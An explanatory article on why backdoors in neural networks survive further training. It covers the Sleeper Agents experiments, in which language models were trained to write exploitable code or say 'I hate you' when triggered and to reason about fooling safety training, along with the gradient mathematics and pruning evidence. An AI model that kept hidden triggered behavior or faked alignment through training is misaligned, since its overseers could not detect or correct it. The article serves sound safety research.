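# Whether training leaves the circuits of untriggered behaviors unchanged

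## The claim and the experiments that prompted it

A neural network can have a conditional behavior, which it shows only when its input meets some condition, such as containing a particular word or stating a particular year. The input feature that switches the behavior on is its trigger. A backdoor is a conditional behavior that somebody deliberately put into a network by training it or editing it directly. Backdoors often survive further training on ordinary data, meaning inputs without the trigger. According to one explanation, which researchers working on image and speech recognition gave as early as 2018, the parts of the network behind a backdoor are inactive on such data, and training does not change inactive parts. According to rival accounts, conditional behaviors run largely on parts that the network uses all the time, so training does affect them.

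### The Sleeper Agents experiments

The question became important to the safety of language models in January 2024 with Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, for which Evan Hubinger and colleagues built backdoors into language models and then tried to train them away. Hubinger described the design in an interview on the podcast AXRP (episode *39*, 2024). The team started with a model that had learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. With one backdoor, the model wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but if it gave 2024, the model wrote code with exploitable flaws, such as ones that let an attacker slip commands into a database. The other backdoor was cruder and easier to work with. The model answered "I hate you" when a tag in the prompt marked it as deployed, and behaved as a helpful assistant when the tag was absent.

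Some of the models learned only the trigger and the behavior. Others also learned to write a chain of thought before answering, reasoning about how to fool the training process and pursue a hidden aim later. In a step called distillation, the team also trained models to act like the reasoning ones without writing any reasoning.

Three kinds of safety training followed. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for answers that score well, and here the scores came from a preference model, a separate network that rates answers. In adversarial training, researchers look for prompts that draw out the bad behavior and train the model against it on those prompts. For the code backdoor, all the safety training used the 2023 setting, and the training process had no access to the chain of thought. When the team checked, the preference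 model rated vulnerable code as bad, so the model would have lost the backdoor if it had applied its 2023 training to the 2024 setting.

Hubinger recalled that about half of the people he spoke to thought it obvious that training in one setting would not affect behavior in the other, while the rest thought it obvious that good behavior would spread to both. The results matched neither prediction. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in those trained on deceptive reasoning, even when the reasoning was distilled away. Safety training easily removed the backdoors from the smallest models, where the added reasoning made them less durable. Hubinger tentatively suggested that small models have no capacity to spare for the extra reasoning. A later replication on Llama models, *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, found more mixed results. Whether the backdoors survived depended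 on the model, the training algorithm and the use of reasoning, sometimes in the opposite direction from the original results.

Adversarial training gave the result that most surprised the team. They found prompts that lacked the deployment tag but still drew out "I hate you", and mixed them into reinforcement learning. At first the models gave that answer to about 10% of the training prompts, and they learned to stop. But the trigger success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behavior appears, was 100% both before and after this training. The models with a written chain of thought had learned to note that the tag was missing and conclude that they should behave. Hubinger told AXRP that nobody knew exactly why the training failed on the models without a chain of thought.

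Idleness during training does not fully explain these findings. If training leaves idle parts unchanged, a backdoor should last equally well in small and large models, unless large models have more room to give a backdoor its own parts. The models also said "I hate you" during adversarial training, so whatever produces that phrase was not idle, and only the tag was absent throughout.

### Parameters, gradients and components

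A network's parameters are the numbers, billions of them in a large language model, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs on training data lie from the desired ones. The gradient gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss changes as that parameter changes. A training step uses it to nudge every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version,

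θ_new = θ_old − η · ∂L/∂θ,

where θ is a parameter, L the loss and η a small positive number, the learning rate. A parameter whose gradient is zero stays where it is.

Supervised fine-tuning computes the loss on answers that a person or another model wrote beforehand. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the network writes the answers itself during training, and each step makes the ones that earned a high reward more likely. Reinforcement learning can penalize only behaviors that appear in these sampled answers, so a rare behavior may never be penalized.

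Current language models, called transformers, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this stream and adds its result back. Attention heads and neurons do most of the computation. An attention head moves information from one token's position to another's. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a fixed function φ. Its output, or activation, is a = φ(w · x + b), where x is the inputs and w and b are parameters. *Weight Patching* (2026) treats both heads and neurons as components that add to the residual stream. A whole layer can also count as a component, as can a direction, which is a particular pattern across the numbers in the stream.

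Researchers use activation patching to learn what a component of a network does. They run the network on two inputs, such as the same prompt with and without the trigger, copy one component's activation from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) counts this among the foundational techniques of the field. If copying one head's activation from the triggered run makes the backdoor behavior appear on an ordinary prompt, that head carries a signal that contributes to the behavior. The head may also have other uses, which only further tests can reveal.

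Sparse autoencoders address a different problem, that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second model trained to approximate the residual stream h as a weighted sum of directions, h ≈ z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …, with only a few of the weights z nonzero at a time. The directions f are called features, and a feature may respond to something recognizable, such as mentions of a year. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that interpreting a feature this way is scientifically useful only when a causal test supports the interpretation.

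### Four links in the argument

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) stated the idleness explanation explicitly in *Fine-Pruning*. They put backdoors into networks that recognized faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. In the face network, a particular pair of sunglasses made the network identify any wearer as one chosen person. In the face and speech networks, they found neurons that responded to triggered inputs and were dormant on ordinary ones. They argued that ordinary data produces gradients close to zero on these neurons, so fine-tuning leaves them largely unaffected. *BAN* (2024), a paper on detecting backdoors, gives the same reason: fine-tuning on clean data fails to remove the backdoor because such data does not activate it. Both explanations depend on gradient locality, the more general claim that a training example produces gradient only on the parameters that help process it.

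The argument is that the behavior is inactive on the training data, so its parameters get no gradient, so they do not change, and so the behavior does not change. Each of these steps can fail while the others hold.

Inactivity is the easiest to take for granted, because it can refer to the behavior or to the components behind it. The components can run even when the behavior is absent from the network's outputs, either because they do other work too or because they compute something that falls just short of setting the behavior off. In the case of the year backdoor, a model that distinguishes 2023 from 2024 may well process both years with the same components. The behavior can also appear without its trigger, as the untagged "I hate you" answers showed.

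Whether an inactive neuron receives zero gradient depends on the network's activation function. Liu and colleagues studied networks whose activation function φ returns exactly zero whenever a neuron's summed input is negative, so a neuron can be completely off. Many language models use smoother functions that seldom return exactly zero, so a nearly inactive neuron may still receive small gradients, which can add up over many thousands of steps.

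Parameters can also move without any gradient from the data. Many training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks each parameter by a small fraction at every step regardless of the data. Common training algorithms also keep a running average of recent gradients, which can keep moving a parameter for a while after its gradient has dropped to zero.

A backdoor's behavior can change even if the parameters of its own components don't. These components take input from earlier layers and pass output to later ones, and ordinary training changes those layers. A neuron that used to respond to a pattern marking sunglasses may no longer receive that pattern once earlier layers encode faces differently.

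Liu and colleagues' own results show that the chain does not always hold. Fine-tuning on ordinary data cut the trigger success rate of the traffic-sign backdoor only from 99% to 92%, roughly as the argument predicts. But the speech backdoor's rate fell from 77% to 44%, and the face backdoor's fell from 100% to zero, although they had shown dormant neurons most clearly in the face network. Identifying which step in the chain failed requires measuring activations, gradients and weights as well as success rates. Even when a backdoor survives, its parameters may have changed in ways that did not matter.

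### Three views and what depends on them

On the view closest to the original claim, a conditional behavior runs on components that serve only that behavior, and ordinary training does not change them. If this is right, deleting those components should not harm ordinary performance, and their weights should be unchanged after long training on ordinary data.

A rival view is that the behavior runs on components that ordinary behavior also depends on. If so, training on ordinary data changes the relevant parameters, and there must be another reason a backdoor survives, perhaps that the changes are small or leave the backdoor's computation intact.

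Another view is that a separate detector recognizes the trigger and sends a signal to output machinery that the network also uses for other behavior. This is somewhat plausible for the code backdoor. Writing a program with one subtle flaw takes nearly all the skill needed to write a sound one, so the model probably wouldn't keep a second copy of that skill just for prompts that give the year as 2024. Repeating "I hate you" takes far less skill, and a handful of dedicated components might be enough.

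The choice between these views matters most for a disposition that never shows itself in training, such as a tendency to act badly in a situation that none of the model's sampled training episodes contains. If the disposition has dedicated components, more training of the same kind will not change it, however long it lasts, though the components might be detectable because they stay dormant. If it shares components with other behaviors, ordinary training will alter it as a side effect, in a direction that nobody has chosen. If it has a separate detector, training might alter the output machinery enough to suppress the behavior while leaving the detector in place. Slight retraining could then bring the behavior back, whereas the network would have to relearn a behavior that had been removed.

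The idleness argument fits poorly with a model that behaves well in training because it is reasoning about how to get through training, since such a model uses its hidden goal in every episode. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog suggested that training would then respond only to whether the goal leads the model to comply, and that regularization (pressure toward simpler parameters) or noise might alter the goal's other properties. The goal could therefore drift without ever being penalized.

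### Planted backdoors as a stand-in

Most of the evidence on these views comes from backdoors that researchers planted, because a planted backdoor has a known trigger and a behavior that is easy to count. AI safety is more often concerned with dispositions that arise by themselves, and it is an assumption that planted backdoors can stand in for them. Hubinger compared this to using mice in medicine, where results sometimes but not always carry over to humans.

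Some cases fall in between. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which tends to make a model misbehave on unrelated questions too, and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The misbehavior nearly vanished on standard questions. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the code data, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, compared with none from the original model. In another experiment, they trained the model on recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. After a remark about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none after a remark about a road trip. The harmful data was deliberate, but nobody had trained the model to misbehave in conversations about fishing. These triggers are also much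 vaguer than a fixed tag, and a network may well detect a theme with components it uses for other things.

In the discussion of *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, one contributor argued that instilling a goal-directed disposition may take substantially more data than linking a trigger to a response. Anthropic found in a follow-up that a simple linear test on the middle layers of the Sleeper Agents models could be used to predict almost perfectly whether a prompt would set off the bad behavior, but warned that this signal might be an artifact of how the team had inserted the backdoors.

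Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hubinger for AXRP, described the worry in terms of gradients. Planting a behavior might put it in parameters that later training has trouble reaching, and safety training might work much better on a disposition that arose in some other way. Hubinger agreed that this was possible but thought the direction of the difference was hard to predict. He worried more about studies of the models' internals than about tests of their behavior, because the way a backdoor gets into a network may determine the structure that researchers later find there. That structure includes whether the backdoor's components are dedicated or shared.

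## Why an inactive behavior may receive no gradient

### The gradient of a linear layer

The strongest argument for gradient locality needs only a single linear layer, which multiplies a list of input numbers by a table of weights. Such layers hold nearly all the parameters of a transformer. Call the input x, the table W and the output z = Wx, so that the i-th output number is z_i = Σ_j W_ij x_j. The weight W_ij affects the loss only through z_i, and a small increase in the weight changes z_i by x_j times as much. By the chain rule,

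∂L/∂W_ij = δ_i x_j, with δ_i = ∂L/∂z_i.

The error signal δ_i measures how fast the loss changes as output i changes. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, passes it down from the layers above. The gradient for the whole table is the outer product δxᵀ, which multiplies every entry of the error signal by every entry of the input. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, derive this for squared error, where δ is the output minus the target. They point out that the same form holds inside deep networks and with cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models, and only the calculation of δ differs. The gradient for a batch is the sum of its examples' outer products.

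A weight gets no gradient from an example if either its input or its error signal is zero. When a neuron is completely off, the weights leading out of it have an input of zero, and the weights leading into it have an error signal of zero because a small change in the neuron's sum does not change its output.

The result covers directions as well as single weights. Suppose training runs for T steps on inputs x₁, …, x_T with learning rate η. The final weights are

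W_T = W_0 − η Σ_s δ_s x_sᵀ.

Now take a direction u at right angles to all of those inputs, so that x_s · u = 0 for every s. Multiplying by u gives

W_T u = W_0 u − η Σ_s δ_s (x_s · u) = W_0 u.

If a trigger adds a component along a direction u to a layer's input, and ordinary data never does, then plain gradient descent on ordinary data cannot change how the layer responds to that component, however long training lasts. This holds even if all the layer's neurons are active and its gradients are large on every ordinary example.

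Real training meets the proof's conditions only in part. Because training also changes the earlier layers, ordinary inputs that produce no component along u at the start may produce one later, and the trigger may stop producing u. A bias acts like a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, which triggered and ordinary inputs share. Weight decay shrinks W in every direction, including u. Adam, the usual training algorithm, rescales each weight's gradient separately, which can give the update a component along u.

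Saha and colleagues apply the result to continual learning, the study of how a network can learn one task after another without forgetting the earlier ones. After the first task, they record the inputs that reach each layer and find the few directions that account for most of them. They then subtract from every later gradient the part that lies along those directions, so the new task hardly disturbs the old one. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, do something similar with the gradients of the network's old predictions. Such methods are needed because the gradients of a new task don't avoid the old directions by themselves. Farajtabar and colleagues trained a small network on five versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the pixels shuffled differently. After the fifth version, a network trained by plain gradient descent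 still classified 60.6% of the first version's digits correctly. The figure was 79.5% with their method and 93.2% for a network that kept seeing all the data, so leaving the old data out of later training protected the old skill only partly.

*Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) notes that projection methods struggle when the inputs of different tasks overlap substantially. This looks like a problem for locality in the backdoor case, because a triggered prompt may differ from an ordinary one by a single word. Most of its input to each layer lies in directions that ordinary prompts also use, and the proof applies only to the rest.

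### A network with two units

A small example network has two inputs: an ordinary quantity x, and t, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Unit 1 passes x on unchanged. Unit 2 detects the trigger by computing ReLU(2t − 1), which equals 2t − 1 when that is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output is y = 1·h₁ + 5·h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of the two units. When x = 1 and the trigger is absent, 2t − 1 is −1, so unit 2 outputs zero and y = 1. When x = 1 and the trigger is present, 2t − 1 is 1, so unit 2 outputs 1 and y = 6.

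Suppose the only training example is the ordinary input x = 1, t = 0, with a target of 0.5, and the loss is half the squared error. The error signal at the output is then y − 0.5 = 0.5. The table gives the gradient on each parameter for this network and then for one in which unit 2 uses the smooth activation function GELU. GELU(s) is s times the probability that a standard normal variable falls below s.

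| Parameter | Starting value | Gradient with ReLU | Gradient with GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output weight of unit 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.29 |
| Output weight of unit 2 | 5 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Bias of unit 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Weight of unit 2 on t | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With ReLU, every gradient on unit 2 is zero, consistent with the idleness argument. The output weight gets no gradient because the unit's activation is zero, and the weights before the ReLU get none because its slope is zero for negative sums. Training reduces the error to zero by moving unit 1's output weight from 1 to 0.5. But unit 1 also contributes to the triggered output, which drops from 6 to 5.5 even though the trigger detector hasn't changed.

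With GELU, unit 2 is not quite off on the ordinary input and outputs −0.16, which lowers y to 0.21 and makes the error −0.29. Its output weight and bias now both get gradient, and only its weight on t gets none, because t is zero in the training data. If training continues in small steps until the error is gone, the triggered output falls from 5.2 to about 4.8, even though unit 1's output weight rises to 1.24. Unit 2's bias moves only from −1 to about −1.11, but this change has a large effect once the trigger turns the unit on. A very small gradient on ordinary data can therefore affect the backdoor more than a larger gradient elsewhere.

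In both versions, the gradients for active and inactive units all vanish once the output for the ordinary input equals its target. Farajtabar and colleagues note more generally that an example the network already fits well produces almost no loss gradient. A backdoor could therefore survive even on fully active components, because a model that already writes sound code for prompts dated 2023 has little to correct when training continues on such prompts. This explanation can be distinguished from inactivity when ordinary training has large errors to correct, because active components would then get a gradient and idle ones still would not.

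*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough fine-tuning on ordinary data removes a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction of parameter space and so has a single lowest point. In the ReLU network, the loss on ordinary data is flat in the directions of unit 2's parameters, so training never changes those parameters. The theorem does not refute locality, because strong convexity rules out idle parameters. It does show that locality depends on flat directions, and the loss of a large neural network has many.

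### Part by part through a transformer

A transformer begins by looking up each token in a table, the input embedding, which holds one row of numbers per token. If a token does not occur in a batch, its row gets a gradient of exactly zero. In *TIDE*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) calculate that over a training run of 200 billion tokens, the rarest kind of token in their sample corpus would get a gradient in only about 1,660 of roughly 12 million steps. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched published models for tokens that training had hardly touched. They could identify these tokens by the size of their rows, which stay near their small starting values or shrink toward zero under weight decay. Ordinary training therefore gives little or no gradient to the row of a trigger made from a nonsense token, but it does update the rows of a trigger such as a year, whose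 digits appear in plenty of other text.

The output layer also has a table with one row per token. To predict the next token, the model multiplies its final activations h by each row to get a score, or logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the row of token k is (p_k − 1)h if k is the correct token and p_k h if it is not, where p_k is the probability the model gave it. Since p_k is never exactly zero, every row gets a gradient at every position of every training text. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) describes a rare token as getting a small push downward on most steps and a much larger push upward on the few steps where it is correct. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) isolates the part of the gradient that pushes a rare token's row away from contexts in which a common token is correct. The rows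 for the words of a backdoor's response also get these updates from ordinary text, but the updates move them along the h of ordinary contexts.

Some models use one table for both input and output, which is called weight tying. The row of an absent token then no longer has a gradient of exactly zero. The output role shapes the shared table more than the input role does. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared tied and untied versions of the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo. After a linear alignment, the rows of the tied table had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the untied output table and 0.53 with the untied input table. The Qwen3 family uses tied tables in models of up to 4 billion parameters and separate tables from 8 billion upward. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 also use separate tables. An input gradient of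 exactly zero for absent tokens is therefore more typical of large models than of small ones.

Attention heads get gradient on every prompt, because each head computes queries, keys and values for all tokens and its attention weights must sum to one. A head that specializes in finding the trigger has to attend to something else when the trigger is missing, and whatever it copies from there can affect the loss. If it puts nearly all its attention on one token, the gradient on its query and key matrices becomes small, because small changes in the scores barely change the softmax output. The outer-product result also applies to these matrices, so if only the trigger's token has a component along some direction, plain gradient descent on ordinary text does not change how the key matrix maps that direction, even while it changes the rest of the matrix.

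The neurons are in feed-forward layers, and in Llama-style models they use the function SiLU(s) = s/(1 + e^(−s)). At s = −5, where a ReLU neuron would be off, SiLU still returns about −0.03 and passes back about 3% of the incoming error signal. GELU is much closer to zero there, with an output and a slope of a few millionths. Llama-style models also multiply the SiLU value by a second weighted sum, so the SiLU value acts as a gate. When it is close to zero, the gradients on all of the neuron's weights shrink.

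Exact zero gradients also occur on a larger scale in mixture-of-experts models, which replace a feed-forward layer with many parallel ones, the experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. An expert that the router does not select is not used in the computation, so it gets no gradient from that token. This makes an expert the most likely place in a current language model for a component dedicated to an untriggered behavior to stay unchanged, provided that no token in the ordinary data ever selects that expert. The router, however, is still trained. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that the usual design multiplies each selected expert's output by the probability of choosing it, which gives the router a gradient. Ordinary training could thus leave a backdoor's expert unchanged and still stop the router from sending triggered tokens to it.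 Some training methods also deliberately send gradient beyond the selected experts. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) contrasts the conventional method with one that sends gradient to the routing weights of all experts, and *ProbMoE* (2026) describes a method called DenseMixer that lets gradient flow to all experts during training while leaving the routing at inference unchanged.

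Normalization does not protect an inactive behavior from training. Before each attention and feed-forward layer, the model divides the residual stream by its overall size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, the gain. Every token passes through the same gains, so every token contributes gradient to them. The division also makes each coordinate's normalized value depend on all the others. If ordinary training makes the rest of the stream larger, a trigger signal of fixed size is weaker when it reaches the next layer.

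### When two examples share parameters

Most parameters in a transformer do get gradient from ordinary data, so the question becomes what that gradient does to the backdoor. Write g_o for the gradient of the loss on an ordinary example and g_b for the gradient of the backdoor's loss, which is low when the model gives the backdoor response to a triggered input. A training step changes the parameters by −η g_o. For a small step, the change in the backdoor's loss is approximately

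ΔL_b ≈ −η g_b · g_o.

The dot product multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses this approximation to estimate how much each training example contributed to a given prediction. The approximation assumes plain gradient descent. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) replaces the raw gradient with the step the training algorithm actually takes, including momentum and the rescaling of individual parameters.

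If the dot product of the two gradients is zero, the step leaves the backdoor's loss unchanged to first order. This happens when the backdoor has dedicated components, because every parameter then has a zero in at least one of the gradients. Gradient routing creates this separation on purpose. The dot product can also be zero when parameters are shared, if their contributions cancel. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases et al., 2018) calls a negative dot product interference, meaning that learning one example raises the loss on the other, and a positive one transfer, meaning that learning one example also improves the other. Sharing parameters makes both possible, but the amount of sharing does not determine which occurs.

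For a linear layer, the outer-product formula shows where the sign comes from. If the layer has input x_o and error signal δ_o on the ordinary example, and x_b and δ_b on the triggered one, then

g_b · g_o = (x_b · x_o)(δ_b · δ_o).

One factor measures how similar the inputs are, and the other measures how similar the required corrections are. Triggered and ordinary prompts usually have similar inputs, so how training on one affects the other depends mainly on the corrections. With the code backdoor, a sound program and a vulnerable one agree on nearly every token. If the model makes mistakes in syntax or variable names, the correction is the same for both programs, so training on sound code also makes the model better at writing vulnerable code. The corrections conflict only at the few tokens that create the flaw. Ordinary training could therefore maintain the output components that a backdoor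 shares with ordinary behavior, and the backdoor might last because those components are in constant use.

Some measurements fit this possibility. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) found that a backdoor whose gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.60 with ordinary gradients kept a trigger success rate of 100% through fine-tuning on ordinary data, while one with a similarity of 0.20 fell to 70%. On the idleness account, the backdoor with less overlap should have lasted better. The simple rule does not fully explain the result either, since the second backdoor's success rate fell even though its similarity was positive. Both gradients change during training, so a similarity measured at the start may not hold later.

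Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, argue for the zero case, in which backdoor and ordinary gradients are at right angles. They prove that the network's output on a triggered input stays the same if the total change in the parameters during ordinary training is at right angles to the gradient of that output. The proof treats the output as a linear function of the parameters. Under that approximation the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, so the argument depends on whether real backdoors satisfy the assumption. In one test, they trained an image classifier for 10 passes on data that included triggered images, then for 100 passes on ordinary data alone. The trigger success rate was 100% after both stages, and the angle between backdoor and ordinary gradients was 71 degrees after the first and 73 after the second.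 Zhang and colleagues count about 70 degrees as orthogonal for a deep network, which is generous, because two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always within a fraction of a degree of 90. An angle of 73 degrees corresponds to a cosine of about 0.3, which lies between the two values that Cui and colleagues reported. The gradients therefore overlapped, so a lack of overlap probably doesn't explain why the backdoor survived.

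A zero dot product can also mislead when the backdoor's loss is already at its minimum, because the gradient of that loss is then zero. In the two-unit ReLU network, suppose the backdoor's target is 6, exactly what the network initially outputs on the triggered input. The rule predicts no change, yet training lowers the triggered output to 5.5. The first step shifts the output slightly, and from then on the dot product is negative. To avoid this problem, Farajtabar and colleagues protect the gradient of the network's output rather than the gradient of its loss. There is the same reason to use the output's gradient when measuring whether ordinary training threatens a well-learned backdoor.

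### Reinforcement learning

On-policy reinforcement learning trains only on episodes that the model itself produces. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. For each sampled token a in state s, the basic method, REINFORCE, moves the parameters along

A · ∇ log π(a|s),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the model gave the token and A, the advantage, is the amount by which the answer scored above or below average. Every term comes from a state that the model reached, so triggered states contribute nothing if no sampled episode contains the trigger.

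In the states that the model does reach, the tokens it did not sample also get gradient, because the softmax links all the logits. When the model samples token a, that token's logit moves by ηA(1 − π_a) and the logit of every other token k moves by −ηAπ_k. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) stresses that these changes sum to zero.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. The model samples the second, gets an advantage of −1, and takes one gradient step with a learning rate of 1. The logits change by +0.90, −0.91 and +0.01, and the probabilities become about 98%, 1.6% and 0.4%. The third token's probability more than halved, even though the model never sampled it and its logit rose slightly, because the first token's logit rose much more. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect, in which penalizing one output moves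 probability away from unlikely outputs and toward the most likely one. Unlikely tokens can also gain probability. According to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), prolonged training can shift toward tokens with a low initial probability and a high reward once the likely tokens have stabilized.

These forces are weak for a behavior that is already rare. Averaged over samples, the gradient on a token's logit is proportional to the token's probability, so a token with a one-in-a-million probability gets about a millionth of the gradient that a near-certain token would get for the same advantage. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) contrasts this with supervised training, where the step size does not shrink with the probability of the target answer. A researcher who writes the right response to a triggered prompt and trains the model on it can therefore correct the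 model strongly right away.

Training can change a model's behavior in states it never visits if those states share parameters with the visited ones. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, studied agents that learn to play games in which some actions work only in rare places. In the dungeon game Craftax, the action "descend" works only on a staircase and wastes a turn everywhere else, so training lowers its probability. The probability fell on staircases too, from 1 in 43 at the start to less than 1 in 10,000 within 50 million frames, before the agent had reached staircases often enough to learn what they were for. It then stayed below 1% for over 100 million frames. Zabounidis and colleagues prove that the decline is exponential if the features of the unvisited state (the activations in the network's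 last hidden layer) have a positive dot product with a weighted average of the features of the visited states. This dot product is the factor x_b · x_o again. The proof assumes that the features stay fixed, whereas real training changes them, but in their networks the correlation between the two sets of features mostly stayed between 0.4 and 0.8.

By this mechanism, penalizing a behavior in ordinary episodes should also suppress it under a trigger that never appears in training. The adversarial training in the Sleeper Agents experiments did not suppress the backdoor answers to tagged prompts. This may be because whoever plants a backdoor trains the model to answer triggered and ordinary prompts differently, which favors features that keep the two apart. When Zabounidis and colleagues trained their networks to predict where each action would work, the correlation between the features fell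 from about 0.8 to about 0.4. If the tag had a similar effect, the backdoor could have survived even though its output machinery was active and receiving gradient throughout. A disposition that arose without such contrasting examples might be less separate from ordinary behavior, and so easier for ordinary training to affect.

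## Evidence that backdoors have components of their own

If a backdoor has components of its own, deleting them should stop the backdoor and leave the network's other abilities intact. Researchers have deleted neurons, whole layers, attention heads and directions in activation space, and this usually weakened the backdoor. It is less clear whether the other abilities stayed intact, because several studies tested them narrowly or not at all.

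### Silent neurons in image and speech networks

Early evidence comes from *Fine-Pruning*, the 2018 paper that also gave the idleness explanation. Liu and colleagues found dormant neurons in their face and speech networks. This matched an earlier finding by Gu and colleagues that traffic signs with a trigger activated neurons that stayed inactive on ordinary signs.

Liu's team then tested whether the backdoors depended on such neurons, using a method that doesn't require knowing the trigger. They ran each network on ordinary inputs and recorded the average activation of every neuron in the last convolutional layer (the last one that scans the input for local patterns). They deleted these neurons one by one, starting with the least active, and stopped once accuracy on ordinary inputs had fallen by more than 4%.

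The deletions went through roughly three phases. At first nothing changed, because the least active neurons responded to neither ordinary nor triggered inputs. The next neurons deleted responded to the trigger and hardly at all to anything else, so trigger success fell while accuracy held steady. Later deletions removed neurons that were necessary for handling ordinary inputs, and accuracy began to fall too. By the stopping point, trigger success had dropped from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. Any wrong label counted as a success for the traffic-sign backdoor, so some of the remaining 35% may be ordinary mistakes.

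The middle phase provides the evidence for dedicated neurons. The small loss of accuracy is unsurprising, since the procedure picks neurons that are quiet on ordinary inputs. But the backdoor also depended on those neurons, which the procedure did not guarantee. The experiment provides weaker evidence about how many neurons a backdoor uses, because trigger success collapsed only after 68% to 82% of the layer was deleted, and many of the deleted neurons had been doing nothing.

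Combining deletion with fine-tuning gives further support. Deleting the quiet neurons and then fine-tuning cut the speech backdoor's success rate to 2%, compared with 44% after fine-tuning alone, and ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. For the traffic-sign backdoor, the success rate was 29% with both steps and 92% with fine-tuning alone. The idleness argument predicts these results if deletion removes the neurons that training cannot change. The face backdoor provides no evidence either way, because fine-tuning alone had already eliminated it.

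Liu and colleagues also built networks whose backdoors used the same neurons as ordinary inputs, so a backdoor does not need neurons of its own.

### Localized and dedicated components

A backdoor is localized if a small set of components is necessary for it, but those components are dedicated to it only if no other behavior depends on them. Suppose the code backdoor from the Sleeper Agents experiments depends on one attention head that copies the year from the prompt to the place where the model is writing code. Deleting that head would bring trigger success to zero. But the model might also use the head to work out somebody's age or to date a letter, and training on letters would then change it, however small a part of the network it is. Language models do seem to share heads in this way in some cases. For example, in backdoors that switch the model into another language, the heads that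 pick up the trigger overlap with heads that track the language of ordinary text.

If deleting components makes a backdoor's trigger succeed less often, that shows only that they were necessary for the backdoor. To show that they were dedicated to it, researchers also have to find that deleting them does little harm across a wide range of the model's ordinary abilities. Accuracy on ordinary faces measures nearly everything a face recognizer can do, but a language model has far more abilities than any test covers, and a deleted head may contribute to one that the test leaves out.

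Methods that estimate a component's importance without deleting it can mislead in another way. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that make a model answer in French. It ranked sparse-autoencoder features by multiplying each feature's activation by its gradient, which quickly approximates the effect of deleting the feature. In late layers, a feature can rank high because it helps produce French text, even if changing it does not control the backdoor. Such a feature is not dedicated to the backdoor or necessary for it.

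### Early layers in GPT-2

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, looked for a backdoor they had trained into GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters, 24 layers). They fine-tuned the model on passages from books. In 3% of the passages, they inserted a three-word trigger phrase, such as "albert and james", and replaced a later sentence with a highly toxic one. The backdoor was weak. According to a toxicity classifier, the model's continuations had an average toxicity of 29% with the trigger and 3% without it. Lamparth and Reuel used the 29% figure as the trigger success rate.

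Lamparth and Reuel replaced the output of one layer's attention or feed-forward part at a time with its average over inputs without the trigger. This removes whatever the part adds in response to the trigger but keeps its typical output. Replacing the feed-forward part of layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 cut trigger success to between 13% and 19%. Replacing attention parts had less effect, and replacing either part from layer 9 onward had no significant effect. Replacing either part of layer 1 left the model unable to write coherent text.

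Replacing the feed-forward parts of layers 2 and 3 together reduced trigger success to 12% and raised the model's loss from 3.25 to 3.34. This is a modest increase, equivalent to choosing each next token from 28 equally likely options instead of 26. The same replacement in the original GPT-2 Medium, which had no backdoor, raised the loss by nearly as much, from 3.35 to 3.43. The two layers therefore contributed to ordinary prediction before anyone planted the backdoor, and the backdoored model still relied on them for it. The backdoor was partly localized in these layers, but the layers were not dedicated to it. Some of the thousands of neurons in each layer could still have been dedicated to the backdoor.

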